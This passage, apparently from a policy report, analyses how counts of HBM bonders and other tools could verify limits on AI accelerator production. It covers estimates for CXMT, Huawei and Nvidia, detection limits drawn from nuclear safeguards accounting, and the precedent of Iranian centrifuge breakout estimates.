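In a June 2026 update, Wang and colleagues estimated that CXMT had HBM capacity of 5,000 wafers a month at the end of 2025 and would have nearly 30,000 at the end of 2026. They put the yield of 8-high HBM3 at 35% for the dies on the wafer and 70% for stacking, or about 25% overall.

The number of stacks these figures imply depends heavily on how an analyst treats the year. If an HBM die is about 11 mm square, roughly 500 fit on a wafer. Of those, 175 work, enough to start about 22 stacks and finish 15.

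| Wafers counted | Wafers | Good 8-high stacks |
|---|---|---|
| Year-end 2026 capacity for 12 months | 360,000 | 5.5 million |
| Straight-line growth during 2026 | 210,000 | 3.2 million |
| Straight-line growth, started five months before the accelerator is finished | 111,000 | 1.7 million |

The last row assumes that CXMT was already starting 5,000 wafers a month from August to December 2025, so it may be slightly too high. The first and last rows differ by a factor of more than three, although both use the same capacity, die size and yields. Two published forecasts could therefore differ by that much even if they use the same assumptions about CXMT's factories. Yield could add another factor of two, since raising the overall yield from 25% to 50% would double every row.

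### Epoch AI's Huawei model

Epoch AI converts wafer capacity into accelerator output in a similar way. It starts from SemiAnalysis's figures for CXMT's wafer capacity, which it treats as year-end rates, and allows five months between starting a wafer and finishing an accelerator. These two choices together cut its 2026 estimate for Ascends with domestic HBM by a factor of four. It then applies yields to get usable memory and assigns Huawei 75% of CXMT's output in 2026, falling to 65% in 2028. It also adds output from XMC, a smaller Chinese memory maker, assuming that XMC makes a tenth as much as CXMT and sells it all to Huawei.

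The last step divides the memory among particular products. Epoch AI assumes that domestic HBM goes into the 96 GB version of the Ascend 950DT, which probably has four 8-high stacks. The median result is 240,000 units in 2026, containing 960,000 stacks. If 80% of packages work, as Epoch AI assumes for earlier Ascends, Huawei would need 1.2 million stacks and CXMT would have to make about 1.4 million in total. That is close to the 1.7 million in the table, but the agreement is weak evidence because both calculations use the same wafer figures.

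The number of accelerators also depends on which product is made. Two million stacks are enough for 250,000 Ascend 910Cs with eight stacks each, or 500,000 Ascend 950DTs with four, before packaging losses.

Epoch AI estimates foreign memory separately. Stockpiled HBM and memory smuggled in 2025 could support 430,000 910Cs in 2026, and newly smuggled HBM could support another 80,000 950DTs. Epoch AI calculates the smuggling figures by dividing unusually high revenue at two distributors of Samsung products by an assumed price of $15 per gigabyte. It calls this part highly speculative and treats it as a scenario.

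Adding the 750,000 Ascend 950PRs, which Epoch AI believes use no HBM, brings the total to 1.5 million. The Wall Street Journal reported that Huawei expected to ship 1.5 million. This supports the total but not the split between memory types, because several errors could cancel out in the total.

Epoch AI also gives its estimate of Huawei's output as a share of Nvidia's computing power. The median for 2026 is just under 4%, and the share is no higher than 6% even at the extremes of the confidence intervals. An error of about two percentage points hardly matters for Epoch AI's question of whether Huawei can catch up with Nvidia. It matters more to a verifier, because 2% of Nvidia's expected output is about 460,000 H100-equivalents.

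The model treats memory as the binding limit through 2028. Epoch AI notes that if logic or packaging turned out to be scarcer, its figures would still be upper bounds on what Huawei could make with domestic HBM.

### How published intervals compare with later evidence

Analysts rarely learn the true number, but in February 2026 Amazon disclosed that 1.4 million of its Trainium2 accelerators had "landed". A month earlier, Epoch AI had published an estimate of 2.5 million, 1.8 times the disclosed number. It had based the estimate on information about Amazon's data centres, including satellite images, and on how Amazon divided its accelerators among customers.

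An error of a factor of 1.8 would fit within the 100-bonder site's band of ×/÷2.3. Epoch AI's documentation also includes a data-centre model with a median of 1.9 million and a 90% range of 1.3 million to 2.7 million. The disclosed figure falls inside that range, near the bottom.

Other checks have gone better. Epoch AI estimated how many H20s Nvidia was left with by dividing the company's $1.9 billion write-off by Epoch's own estimate of what an H20 costs to make. The result matched the range that others had reported independently.

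Epoch AI estimates that Huawei produced 530,000 H100-equivalents in 2025, with a 90% interval of 450,000 to 620,000, or about 17% either way. That interval may be too narrow, because analysts disagree by much more than that about the number of chips. SemiAnalysis counted about 805,000 Ascend chips, the investment research firm Bernstein 700,000, and the US Commerce Department only 200,000. The department may have counted only chips made entirely in China, which would explain much of the gap.

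Bernstein's figure can't be explained that way. It assumes an even split between the 910B and the more powerful 910C, which at Epoch AI's conversion rates is about 390,000 H100-equivalents, below the bottom of the interval. Epoch AI has reason to trust SemiAnalysis more, since SemiAnalysis's work is far more detailed, but the interval mostly reflects uncertainty around the SemiAnalysis estimate rather than the possibility that Epoch AI was wrong to choose it.

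### Accelerators without HBM

Patel and colleagues' forecast for 2026 shows the same problem on a larger scale. They expected that Huawei couldn't make 1 million Ascends without more foreign HBM. Their figure for Ascends with domestic memory is close to Epoch AI's, but Epoch AI's total is far higher, mainly because half of the Ascends it expects don't need HBM.

The bonder equation gives an output of zero for an accelerator without stacked memory, whatever bonder speed and yield are assumed, so widening their ranges can't correct the estimate. Analysts call this model uncertainty, because the error lies in the equation rather than in its inputs.

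Patel and colleagues thought slower types of memory were unsuitable for the leading language models or for large-scale inference. Huawei found a narrower use for them in the 950PR, which it designed for prefill, the stage when a language model processes the whole prompt before answering. Prefill requires a lot of calculation but relatively little memory bandwidth. Generating the answer piece by piece needs much more bandwidth, so Huawei reserves its scarce HBM for the 950DT.

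It is not certain that the 950PR contains no HBM. Zuhair reports in *Huawei Showcases Its ‘Highly Competitive’ AI Chip Roadmap* that Huawei announced the chip with "self-built HBM", but Epoch AI infers from several clues that the memory is closer to LPDDR, the type used in phones. Its bandwidth is half that of the 910C. In a photograph said to show the chip, the memory modules are too far from the logic dies for HBM. Huawei was also mass-producing the 950PR in early 2026, when CXMT was making very little HBM. Epoch AI allows that CXMT may have designed a custom memory that combines features of both types. If that memory is stacked, some of the 950PR's production would require bonders after all.

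The 950PR has the same logic dies as the 950DT, so each has about half the computing power of an H100 on paper. At that rate, 750,000 of them would provide about 380,000 H100-equivalents, or 43% of Huawei's expected computing power for 2026. The 380,000 figure is almost four times the middle test quantity of 100,000.

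## Whether the band is narrow enough to reveal a hidden stockpile

A state could build secret accelerators on machines the verifier doesn't know about, or make more than it declares on machines the verifier has counted. The test for unknown machines depends on how complete the inventory is, while the test for excess output depends on how accurately the verifier can estimate what the known machines made. For the 100-bonder site, that estimate could be off by a factor of 2.3.

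### How few missing bonders would be enough

Suppose a state wants to make 100,000 Blackwell-type accelerators in one year on undeclared bonders. That is about 390,000 H100-equivalents, between the middle and largest test quantities. If its secret line has a packaging yield of 80%, it must start 125,000 packages, which need 1 million good stacks. At a stack yield of 70%, it must start 1.43 million stacks of 12 dies each, which takes about 17 million bonds.

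At 60% utilization, a bonder works 5,256 hours a year. Six or seven machines could make 17 million bonds at 500 dies an hour. At 150 an hour, which allows for old machines or a very cautious process, the state would need about 22.

| Hidden stock (H100-equivalents) | Nvidia-type accelerators | Bonds | Bonders at 500 dies an hour | Bonders at 150 dies an hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 2,600 | 0.45 million | 1, for two months | 1, for seven months |
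| 100,000 | 26,000 | 4.5 million | 2 | 6 |
| 1,000,000 | 260,000 | 45 million | 17 | 57 |

Less powerful accelerators need more bonders for the same computing power. To reach 100,000 H100-equivalents with Ascends that have four 8-high stacks each, a state would need between 4 and 12 bonders.

Seven machines would be only 2 to 4% of the estimated 200 to 350 HBM bonders that suppliers sold in 2025, and 22 would be only 6 to 11%. Before its 2025 expansion, Hanmi's newest factory alone could have built seven in ten days and 22 in a month, based on the capacity given in KED Global's *Hanmi Semiconductor eyes $1.5 billion sales in 2026*.

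Public estimates are too rough to reveal such a gap. The range for all HBM bonders in use at the end of 2025 was 425 to 760, so hundreds could be missing without contradicting it. Inspectors with suppliers' records could do much better by counting machines. *MAPIT User's Guide* (Shoman, 2024), a manual for nuclear accounting software, states that "No measurement, except counting, is completely accurate". If suppliers list 600 serial numbers and inspectors find 593 machines, seven are missing, and the inspectors don't need a statistical test to show it.

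The weak point of the estimate is its list of tools, which may be incomplete. Patel and colleagues report that CXMT stockpiled years' worth of tools in 2024 because it expected US sanctions. They also describe how restricted equipment can reach China through third countries, since Japan and the Netherlands lack re-export controls equivalent to those of the United States. Chinese packaging contractors such as JCET and Tongfu are building their own capacity to stack CXMT's memory, so the bonders may be spread over several companies.

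A list of TC bonders would also omit other machines that can stack memory, such as hybrid bonders, which join copper directly to copper without solder. *Samsung weighs Besi's Korean rivals for 50-bonder hybrid bonding line* (Wang, 2026) reports that Samsung is preparing a line of about 50 hybrid bonders for future HBM and logic chips. If hybrid bonding replaces thermocompression in tall stacks, a verifier who counts only TC bonders will miss a growing share of production.

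A shortage of bonders might make secret purchases harder. *Hanmi Semiconductor speeds up HBM tool output and plants US flag* (Hsiao, 2026) reports that Hanmi expects demand could exceed supply from 2027. Suppliers with long waiting lists would have reason to ask an unfamiliar buyer why it wanted 20 machines. But a shortage also gives ordinary customers a reason to order more machines than they need, and they could later resell some of them.

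Bonders are probably the easiest part of a secret line to hide. The line would also need about 7,800 interposer wafers, 250,000 large logic dies and 17 million working DRAM dies a year. If each wafer holds roughly 500 DRAM dies and 80% of them work, the DRAM would take about 43,000 wafers a year, or 3,600 a month. That is almost three-quarters of CXMT's estimated HBM capacity at the end of 2025, but only 1.4% of the 257,000 wafers a month that Patel and colleagues expected CXMT to process for all types of DRAM in 2026. A state that could add the vertical connections in secret might therefore divert the dies from ordinary memory production.

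### The detection limit for excess output

Suppose the verifier has counted every tool. To check whether a plant made more than it declared, the verifier estimates the plant's output, subtracts the declared figure and raises an alarm if the difference is too large to be an ordinary error.

Let σ be the standard error of the estimate. If the plant is honest, the difference will exceed 1.645σ only 5% of the time, so an alarm set at that level has a false-alarm rate of 5%. If the plant hides a quantity H, the differences will centre on H instead of zero. For 95% of them to exceed the alarm level, H must be another 1.645σ above it:

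H = 1.645σ + 1.645σ = 3.29σ

This is the detection limit. If δ is the relative error and A is the plant's output, then σ = δ × A and the limit becomes:

H = 3.29 × δ × A

The detection limit grows with legitimate production. To detect 100,000 hidden accelerators against 6 million declared ones, about what Epoch AI expects Nvidia to make in 2026, a verifier would need a standard error of about 0.5%. The next table gives the standard error needed to detect each test quantity, for that total and for the 100-bonder site.

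| Hidden stock (H100-equivalents) | Nvidia-type accelerators | Error needed against 2 million declared | Error needed against 6 million declared |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 2,600 | 0.04% | 0.013% |
| 100,000 | 26,000 | 0.4% | 0.13% |
| 1,000,000 | 260,000 | 4% | 1.3% |

The bonder estimate has a standard error of about 50%, so it is better to work with ratios. On the logarithmic scale, the 90% band extends 1.645 standard errors in each direction, and the detection limit is twice that distance. To reach that limit, the ratio of true to declared output must be the square of the factor separating the estimate from either end of the band.

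| Basis of the estimate | Possible error (90%) | True output needed for 95% detection | Hidden accelerators per million declared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bonder count | ×/÷2.3 | 5.3 times the declared output | 4.3 million |
| Industry's average output per bonder | ×/÷2.1 | 4.3 times | 3.3 million |
| Bonder count, with speed known to within 10% | ×/÷1.6 | 2.6 times | 1.6 million |
| Interposer wafers | ×/÷1.2 | 1.5 times | 0.5 million |

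A plant that declared 2 million accelerators would have to make more than 10 million before the bonder test was 95% likely to detect the excess. Even with every factor at its high value, 100 bonders could not make that many. The test would work only against a plant whose declared output was far too low for its number of bonders.

The alarm level for 100 bonders is about 0.9 million accelerators, the bottom of the 90% band. A site that made 2.0 million could declare 0.9 million and hide the other 1.1 million without setting off the alarm. The hidden amount would be more than four times the largest test quantity, 260,000.

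The formula also doesn't account for a cheating state's choice of site. The 95% applies to a site chosen at random, but the state knows how productive its plants are and the verifier doesn't. It would cheat at the plant with the fastest bonders and the best yield, where an ordinary-looking declaration would hide the most output.

Raising the false-alarm rate to 20% would help only a little. The detection limit would fall from 3.29σ to 2.49σ, and a verifier who tested ten honest plants a year would accuse two of them on average. It would help more to accept a 50% chance of detection, which would halve the limit from 3.29σ to about 1.65σ. An even chance of exposure might still deter a cautious government.

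### Material unaccounted for

Nuclear inspectors use the same test. The IAEA calls the difference between the amount of material in a plant's accounts and the amount actually there "material unaccounted for", or MUF:

MUF = beginning stock + additions − removals − ending stock

A packaging plant could keep similar accounts of its memory stacks. Suppose it starts the year with 100,000, receives 1.7 million, and uses or scraps 1.6 million. It should have 200,000 left. If inspectors find 180,000, 20,000 are unaccounted for, enough for 2,500 Blackwell-type accelerators.

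The IAEA treats countable items differently from bulk material such as powders and liquids. For items, material unaccounted for (MUF) should be zero, and any other result calls for an investigation. For bulk material, inspectors expect some difference because measurements are never exact, so they compare MUF with its standard error. Bonders and memory stacks are items, but a plant's output is closer to bulk material if the verifier has to estimate it from machine speeds and yields.

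The IAEA expects an error in a whole material balance of 0.2% at uranium enrichment plants, 0.5% at plants that make plutonium fuel and 1% at plants that separate plutonium from spent fuel. Detecting 100,000 hidden accelerators among 6 million would therefore require an estimate as accurate as the accounts of a plutonium fuel plant, where operators measure the material directly.

Even that accuracy can be inadequate at a large plant. *Can Nuclear Fuel Production in Iran And Elsewhere Be Safeguarded Against Diversion?* (Lyman, 2005) applies the formula to Japan's Rokkasho reprocessing plant, using a calculation by the physicist Marvin Miller. With a 1% error and one inventory a year, the detection limit would be 246 kg of plutonium, more than 30 times the IAEA's goal of 8 kg. A 1% error on 6 million accelerators would give a limit of about 200,000, almost eight times the middle test quantity.

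The IAEA responded to this problem by adopting a looser goal based on what its measurements could detect. The term for this goal had disappeared from its criteria by 1991, and Lyman suggests that dropping it may have served to conceal how poor the measurements were. A verifier of accelerator production would face the same temptation to define a significant violation by what its method can detect.

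An alarm is also only the start of an investigation. By 1994, about 69 kg of plutonium was unaccounted for at a Japanese fuel plant. Much of it was probably powder stuck inside the equipment, but inspectors could measure that powder only to within about 15%, so they could not rule out the theft of 8 kg. The operator spent $100 million on cleaning and replacing equipment, and took more than two years after the problem became public to bring the unaccounted-for amount below 10 kg. A hidden stock of 100,000 H100-equivalents could complete a training run of 10²⁷ operations in three or four months, well before an investigation of that length ended.

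### Why the error doesn't average out over the years

A state might hide a small number of accelerators every year, and it seems natural to expect that the evidence would eventually become clear. Whether it does depends on the type of error. Shoman describes each measurement with this model:

measured value = true value × (1 + r + s)

The random error, r, changes with every measurement. The systematic error, s, is a bias that stays the same until someone recalibrates the instrument. Over n years, random errors partly cancel, so the error they cause in the total grows only with the square root of n. The error caused by the bias grows in proportion to n, as the hidden stock does.

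Suppose a state declares 6 million accelerators a year and hides another 100,000, and the verifier's estimate has a standard error of 1%.

| Years | Hidden stock | Detection limit if the error is random | Detection limit if the error is systematic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100,000 | 197,000 | 197,000 |
| 4 | 400,000 | 395,000 | 790,000 |
| 9 | 900,000 | 592,000 | 1,777,000 |

The hidden stock passes the detection limit after about four years if the errors are random, but never passes it if the error is systematic, even though the stock grows to almost a million accelerators.

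Most of the error in a tool-based estimate is systematic. A verifier who assumes a bonder places 500 dies an hour when it places 360 will make the same mistake every year, at every plant that uses that model of bonder. Errors in yield estimates are partly random because yields change with each new product, but a verifier who relies on the same optimistic source will probably be wrong in the same direction each time.

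Checking more often would not solve this. Shoman cites work by the statisticians Avenhaus and Jaech, who found that splitting a period into shorter ones does not improve the chance of detecting a slow loss. If material disappears gradually over three months, one balance for the whole period detects the loss at least as well as three monthly ones. The same is true of dividing a plant into smaller areas. Frequent balances do help detect a sudden loss, and they narrow down when and where it happened.

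A constant bias cancels out when a verifier compares a plant with its own past. If a plant's declared output per bonder fell by 20% one year with no change in product, the verifier could ask why without knowing the true speed of the machines. A state could avoid such a drop by diverting output from the first declaration onward, or by increasing the diversion slowly as its yields improved.

### The memory that went missing in late 2024

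One large stockpile has already appeared in analysts' estimates. Epoch AI's HBM residual, the supply it cannot attribute to the four leading US designers, reached 36% in the last quarter of 2024, or about $2.65 billion out of $7.5 billion.

On 2 December 2024, the US government announced restrictions on HBM exports to China, with full compliance required by the end of the month. Patel and colleagues estimate that Samsung shipped 7 million stacks to Chinese customers between the announcement and the deadline. At eight stacks per accelerator and a packaging yield of 80%, that would be enough for 700,000 Ascend 910Cs. Even if each accelerator had only the average computing power of Huawei's 2026 products, which is lower than the 910C's, the total would be about 410,000 H100-equivalents, four times the middle test quantity.

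Epoch AI values the shipment at $1.3 billion to $1.7 billion, which would explain half to two-thirds of the residual. This estimate assumes 16 GB stacks, the size used in Huawei's 910B. If the stacks held 24 GB each, the shipment would be worth $2.0 billion to $2.5 billion at the same price per gigabyte, which would explain almost the entire residual.

In the next quarter the residual fell to 15%, or about $940 million, as one would expect if Chinese buyers had stocked up before the deadline and then lost access. This is evidence that component accounts can reveal a large hidden flow.

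But the 36% residual was a much less clear signal than it appears. Epoch AI estimates that the four designers used between 64% and 68% of the world's HBM throughout 2024, so the residual was already at least 32% in the earlier quarters and rose by at most four percentage points. Its value rose by about $1 billion from the third quarter to the fourth, but the whole market grew by $2.6 billion. The residual's later fall to 15% was a much stronger sign, but by then the stacks were in China.

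Hindsight also improved the figures. Epoch AI learned of Nvidia's unsold H20s from the write-down after the April 2025 export restrictions, and assigned about half of their memory to the last quarter of 2024. Around 300,000 H20s with 96 GB each would contain at least $350 million of HBM. An analyst working in January 2025, before the write-down, might have counted Nvidia's own memory as part of the missing supply.

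The residual alone did not show that China or Samsung was involved. Epoch AI could tell stockpiling from other possible causes, such as idle capacity or an error in its model, because it knew about export controls and reports of stockpiling. Without those reports, a verifier would have known only that someone had probably bought a lot of memory.

A smaller violation would not have stood out. The largest test quantity, 260,000 Nvidia-type accelerators, would need about 75 million gigabytes of HBM if each had 288 GB. At $12 to $15 per gigabyte, that memory would cost $0.9 billion to $1.1 billion, about the same as the entire residual in the quiet first quarter of 2025.

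Epoch AI's figures also allow a rough estimate of the detection limit for all of 2025. The four designers used about 90% of a $35 billion HBM market that year, leaving a residual of $3.5 billion. Epoch AI puts the probability that their true use exceeded total supply at about 5%. If the errors follow a bell curve, the residual is about 1.645 standard errors above zero, so one standard error is $2.1 billion. The detection limit would be about $7 billion, a fifth of the world's HBM, or enough for 1.6 million to 2.0 million accelerators with 288 GB each.

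### Stocks of memory and logic dies

The Samsung shipment also shows a more basic problem with tool counts, because the shipping rate did not indicate how many bonders Samsung had. Seven million stacks in a month is a rate of 84 million a year, about as many as the whole world sold in 2025. Samsung's bonders cannot have made them that fast, so most must have come from stock.

For the buyer, a stock of finished memory removes the need for bonders altogether. If W is the number of stacks a plant takes from storage, its output becomes:

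A = ((S + W) × y₂) / k

The number of bonders limits only S, the number of stacks built that year. Patel and colleagues put China's total purchases of foreign HBM at 13 million stacks, of which 11.4 million came directly from Samsung. They calculate that the 13 million stacks are enough for 1.6 million 910Cs. A verifier could have counted every bonder in China correctly and still left all of these chips out of the estimate, because their memory was built abroad.

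Memory is easy to store. A stack measures about 11 × 11 × 0.7 mm, so 7 million of them occupy about 0.6 cubic metres, not counting trays and protective packaging. The stacks for 26,000 Nvidia-type accelerators would take up about 18 litres.

Large stocks are also normal in the industry, so they are harder to treat as suspicious. In January 2026, Nvidia held $3.8 billion of raw materials. Under Epoch AI's assumptions, about $1.4 billion of this was loose memory, more than enough for the largest test quantity.

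Huawei built up a similar stock of logic dies. Patel and colleagues report that it obtained more than 2.9 million Ascend dies from TSMC in violation of US export controls, and that Chinese buyers have used shell companies to place such orders. A 910C has two dies, so these would be enough for about 1.45 million accelerators. Without the TSMC dies, Huawei could not have made nearly as many Ascends in 2024 and 2025, because its Chinese manufacturer, SMIC, was still increasing production.

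A perfect count of TSMC's machines would not have exposed this. TSMC made the dies on known equipment and presumably recorded them correctly in its own books, but it had false information about who the customer was. A machine count would also miss the smuggling of finished accelerators. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers had brought about 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025. In the largest alleged case, US prosecutors accuse employees of a server manufacturer of diverting $2.5 billion worth of Nvidia chips, which Epoch AI equates to about 141,000 H100-equivalents. Those chips came from declared factories and were first sold openly.

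An agreement that began with a count of tools would therefore miss everything its members had already stockpiled. It would also give them a reason to buy as much memory as possible before the agreement took effect, as Chinese companies did in December 2024.

### The case for counting tools anyway

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* argues that tracking chips and their supply chain is more promising than searching for secret data centres, because covert data centres may be hard to find, many small ones can increasingly work together on one training run, and few companies make the chips. Koopmanschap and Barten similarly expect the search for hidden data centres to fail first as the computing power needed for a violation falls. But Epoch AI could trace only 15.7 million of the 20.2 million accelerators in its count to a named owner.

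Both papers rely mainly on tracking individual chips, however. A tool count would support that tracking in three ways.

The tool count sets a ceiling on new production, which is most useful when the count is zero. A country with no bonders and no stored memory cannot make accelerators with HBM. With just one bonder, the ceiling rises to about 68,000 Nvidia-type accelerators a year if every factor is at its high value.

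Inspectors can also use a count to detect violations without estimating output. If an agreement requires states to declare every bonder, an undeclared one is itself a violation, however wide the uncertainty band on output. But inspectors have to find the machine, and if it is an old bonder in a warehouse, the state could claim that leaving it off the declaration was a clerical error.

The third use is checking declarations. A state that under-reports its accelerators must also make its figures for bonders, interposers, substrates and scrap agree with one another. It could under-report the 100-bonder site's output as 0.9 million accelerators without being detected, but a declaration of 0.3 million would need an explanation.

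Tool counts would be more useful under an agreement that stopped production. The detection limit is proportional to legitimate output, so if no output were permitted, there would be no large declared total in which to hide an excess. Koopmanschap and Barten consider a halt feasible because so few plants are involved. Inspectors would then have to confirm that known machines were not running, which is much easier than measuring how many accelerators they made.

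The case against relying on bonder counts is strongest under an agreement that lets normal production continue. Two to six bonders are enough to make the middle test quantity, a busy plant could make that many accelerators without exceeding the ordinary variation in its output, and stored components need no bonders. Half of the Ascend chips that Epoch AI expects in 2026 probably don't use HBM. A favourable result could also do harm if governments took it as proof that there were no secret accelerators and spent less on other ways of finding them.

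### Verdicts for the three test quantities

Neither test can reveal a stockpile of 10,000 H100-equivalents. One undeclared bonder could build the memory for 2,600 Nvidia-type accelerators in two to seven months, and detecting them as excess output from the 100-bonder site would require an error of no more than 0.04%.

The output test also fails for a stockpile of 100,000 H100-equivalents, because it would need an error of no more than 0.4% at a single site, and the bonder estimate has an error of about 50%. The missing-tools test could work only if the inventory were accurate to within a few machines. That is conceivable for bonders sold after an agreement began, with full access to suppliers' records, but not for bonders that companies bought earlier and resold or stored.

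To build a stock of **1 million H100-equivalents** in a year, a state would need 17 to 57 undeclared bonders, or between 5% and 28% of all those sold in 2025. Suppliers' records would probably reveal that many purchases if they were all made after the agreement. The state could instead use six fast bonders for three years. A tool count would still miss the stock if it were made as excess output at the 100-bonder site, because the 260,000 accelerators needed are only 13% of what that site makes in a typical year. Detecting them there would require an estimate with a standard error of about 4%, less than a tenth of the present one.

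## Centrifuge counts and breakout estimates as a precedent

Since the late 2000s, analysts have used counts of Iran's gas centrifuges to estimate the country's breakout time, which is how long it would need to make enough uranium for a bomb. Like the bonder equation, the calculation multiplies the number of machines by the output of each one. Analysts have argued over it in public for years.

### Separative work

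Natural uranium contains about 0.7% uranium-235, the isotope that powers reactors and bombs. Iran's power reactor needs fuel enriched to a few per cent, and a bomb needs about 90%. A centrifuge spins uranium gas so that the heavier isotope, uranium-238, collects near the wall. One machine raises the concentration of uranium-235 only slightly, so plants connect many of them in a cascade, in which each stage feeds slightly richer gas to the next. The material that enters is called the feed, the enriched part the product and the depleted remainder the tails.

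Engineers measure the effort in separative work units (SWU):

V(x) = (2x − 1) × ln(x / (1 − x))

SWU = P × V(p) + R × V(r) − F × V(f)

P, R and F are the kilograms of product, tails and feed, and p, r and f are the fractions of uranium-235 in each. The function V is zero for an even mixture of the two isotopes and rises as the material becomes purer in either one.

The Wisconsin Project's *Iran's Nuclear Potential Before the Implementation of the Nuclear Agreement* assumes that a simple bomb contains 16 kg of weapon-grade uranium and that Iran would lose a fifth of the material in processing, so it would have to produce 20 kg. With feed at 3.5% and tails at 1%, this takes 712 kg of uranium and leaves 692 kg of tails. The formula gives 35 + 3,116 − 2,196 = 955 SWU.

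Enriching natural uranium for the same bomb takes about 4,000 SWU, so three-quarters of the work is already done when the uranium reaches 3.5%. Natural uranium has about 142 other atoms for every atom of uranium-235, and uranium at 3.5% has only 28, so most of the unwanted atoms have been removed while the material is still far from bomb grade.

### A breakout time for Iran's IR-1 machines

The breakout time in months is the work required, divided by the work the machines do in a month:

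months = 12 × SWU needed / (machines × SWU per machine per year)

In October 2015 Iran was running about 9,000 IR-1 centrifuges, its first-generation model, at its main plant in Natanz. Each produced an average of 0.79 separative work units (SWU) a year, according to production data. Together they produced 7,110 SWU a year, or 592 a month, so 955 SWU would have taken 1.6 months. The Wisconsin Project repeats the calculation for the two limits in the 2015 nuclear deal.

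| IR-1 machines | SWU per month | Months from natural uranium | Months from 3.5% uranium |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9,000 (running in October 2015) | 592 | 6.8 | 1.6 |
| 6,104 (most the deal allowed Iran to install) | 402 | 10 | 2.4 |
| 5,060 (most it allowed to enrich) | 333 | 12 | 2.9 |

These times include only the production of the uranium. Former US officials have said that building the weapon could take about another year, according to the Arms Control Association's *The Limits of Breakout Estimates in Assessing Iran's Nuclear Program* (2020).

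### Why analysts disagreed

Published breakout estimates varied far more than the centrifuge counts did. In 2011, three groups used the same inspection data and produced estimates that differed by a factor of 12.

| Date | Source | Estimated breakout time |
|---|---|---|
| 2011 | Gregory Jones, NPEC | 2 months |
| 2011 | Institute for Science and International Security | At least 6 months |
| 2011 | International Institute for Strategic Studies | At least 2 years |
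| 2012 | Maseh Zarif, American Enterprise Institute | 3 weeks at Natanz |
| 2012 | Institute for Science and International Security | At least 2–4 months at Natanz |
| Before the 2013 interim deal | Arms Control Association | About 2–3 months |

The first three figures come from *Recalibrating Tehran's Nuclear Breakout Capability* (Jones 2011) and a reply to it, *Debunking Gregory Jones Again* (Albright and Walrond 2011). The 2012 figures come from *The Iranian Nuclear Program* (Zarif 2012) and The Iran Primer's *Iran's Enrichment Pace*. The gap mattered politically because, as Jones wrote, "diplomatically six months is an eternity", whereas inspectors might not detect a two-month breakout in time.

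Breakout estimates differed partly because analysts assumed different outputs per machine. Early estimates often used a rated capacity of about 2 SWU a year. An article in Nuclear Engineering International instead used IAEA records of the gas entering and leaving the cascades, and got 0.44. The Federation of American Scientists' *Figuring Out Fordow* argued that the usual figures rested on hearsay or on analysts citing one another. Albright and Brannan (2009), in *Critique of Recent Bulletin of Atomic Scientists article*, disputed the federation's analysis, which had concluded that 3,000 machines at Iran's Fordow plant would need about a year to enrich enough uranium for one bomb. According to Iran Watch's *Fordow's Nuclear Potential*, the same 3,000 machines would need two years at 0.5 SWU each, but six months at 2 SWU.

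Both sides' early estimates proved inaccurate. By 2011 Jones was using 0.89 and his critics suggested that output might have fallen to 0.74, so output per machine was well above 0.44 but far below 2. The United States also obtained its own cascade of IR-1s to test its assumptions, according to a New York Times report cited by the Arms Control Association.

Analysts also disagreed about whether to count idle machines. FPRI's *Seven Problems with John Kerry's Iranian Nuclear Clock* (2015) counted 18,458 installed IR-1s, of which about 10,180 were operating. Including the idle ones cuts the breakout time by 45%. An Iranian study left out half of the installed machines, which the Institute for Science and International Security's *Iranian Breakout Study Drastically Underestimates Time to Nuclear Weapon* called a basic flaw. The number running could also change within days. Inspectors found no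 machines enriching at Natanz on 16 November 2010 and about 4,600 six days later. The Wisconsin Project notes that Iran may have run more machines when inspectors were away, which would make each one look more productive than it was.

The feed matters even more, because starting with stockpiled uranium enriched to 3.5% cuts the time by a factor of four, and later, more enriched stocks cut it further. Iran Watch's *Iran's Nuclear Timetable* estimates that uranium already at 60% needs only 96 more SWU per bomb, which 9,000 IR-1s could supply in five days.

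Analysts also disagreed about how Iran would rearrange its cascades, which it had built to make reactor fuel. Jones assumed that Iran would feed their product back in, enriching it from 3.5% to 19.7% and then to 90%. The second step requires a slower flow of gas, and he cited a published calculation that this would waste only 3% of capacity. Albright's group expected a large loss and quoted a former IAEA official who doubted that the step was possible. Jones replied that Iran could split it in two, but conceded that this would raise the amount of 19.7% uranium needed from about 160 kg to 360 kg.

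The Institute later ran computer simulations with the University of Virginia. In *Iranian Breakout Estimates and Enriched Uranium Stocks*, Albright and Burkhard conclude from these simulations that simple separative-work calculations seriously underestimate breakout time. For Iran's 18,000 machines before the deal took effect, their calculator gives 2.2 months to produce 25 kg of weapon-grade uranium, while the simple division gives 1.0 month. Cascade losses and set-up time probably account for most of the difference. Nobody has been able to check either figure, since Iran never attempted a breakout.

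Albright and Burkhard describe their result as a "credible worst-case estimate", not a best guess, so part of the disagreement was about what the number was for. A government deciding how often to inspect needs the shortest plausible time, but one trying to predict what Iran will do needs different information. The Arms Control Association objects to breakout estimates in general because they measure capability, not intent. Iran's estimated breakout time fell from about 12 months to between three and six months in the year before June 2020, but the State Department still judged that Iran was not working on a weapon.

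### What the 2015 deal added

The deal, formally the Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action, aimed for a breakout time of a year. According to the Washington Institute, such a target should allow enough time to detect a violation and act on it. The institute expected inspectors to notice an unconcealed breakout within two weeks, and the IAEA's board to need another week or two to respond. That would leave the rest of the year for diplomacy, sanctions or force.

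The limit on machines was not enough on its own, because 5,060 IR-1s with plenty of 3.5% enriched uranium could have produced enough weapons-grade uranium for one bomb in 2.9 months. The deal therefore also capped Iran's stock at 300 kg of uranium gas enriched to no more than 3.67%, well short of the roughly 1,050 kg needed for one bomb.

Two different calculations support the 12-month figure. The Wisconsin Project divides the enrichment work needed, starting from natural uranium, by the output of 5,060 centrifuges. It ignores both the enriched uranium the deal let Iran keep and any centrifuges Iran might reinstall. Albright and Burkhard include that uranium, reinstalled IR-1s and cascade losses, and get 12.4 months. Their estimate falls to seven or eight months if Iran also reinstalls its 1,000 IR-2m centrifuges, a more advanced model that the deal had put in storage. The 12-month figure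 therefore depends on the assumption that Iran would not reinstall these centrifuges, even though it was known to have them.

Inspectors also had to know whether Iran was making new centrifuges. The deal let the IAEA continuously monitor the equipment that makes rotor tubes (the spinning cylinders inside a centrifuge) and bellows (the flexible joints between sections of a rotor). A state building a secret plant would have had to make these parts secretly too.

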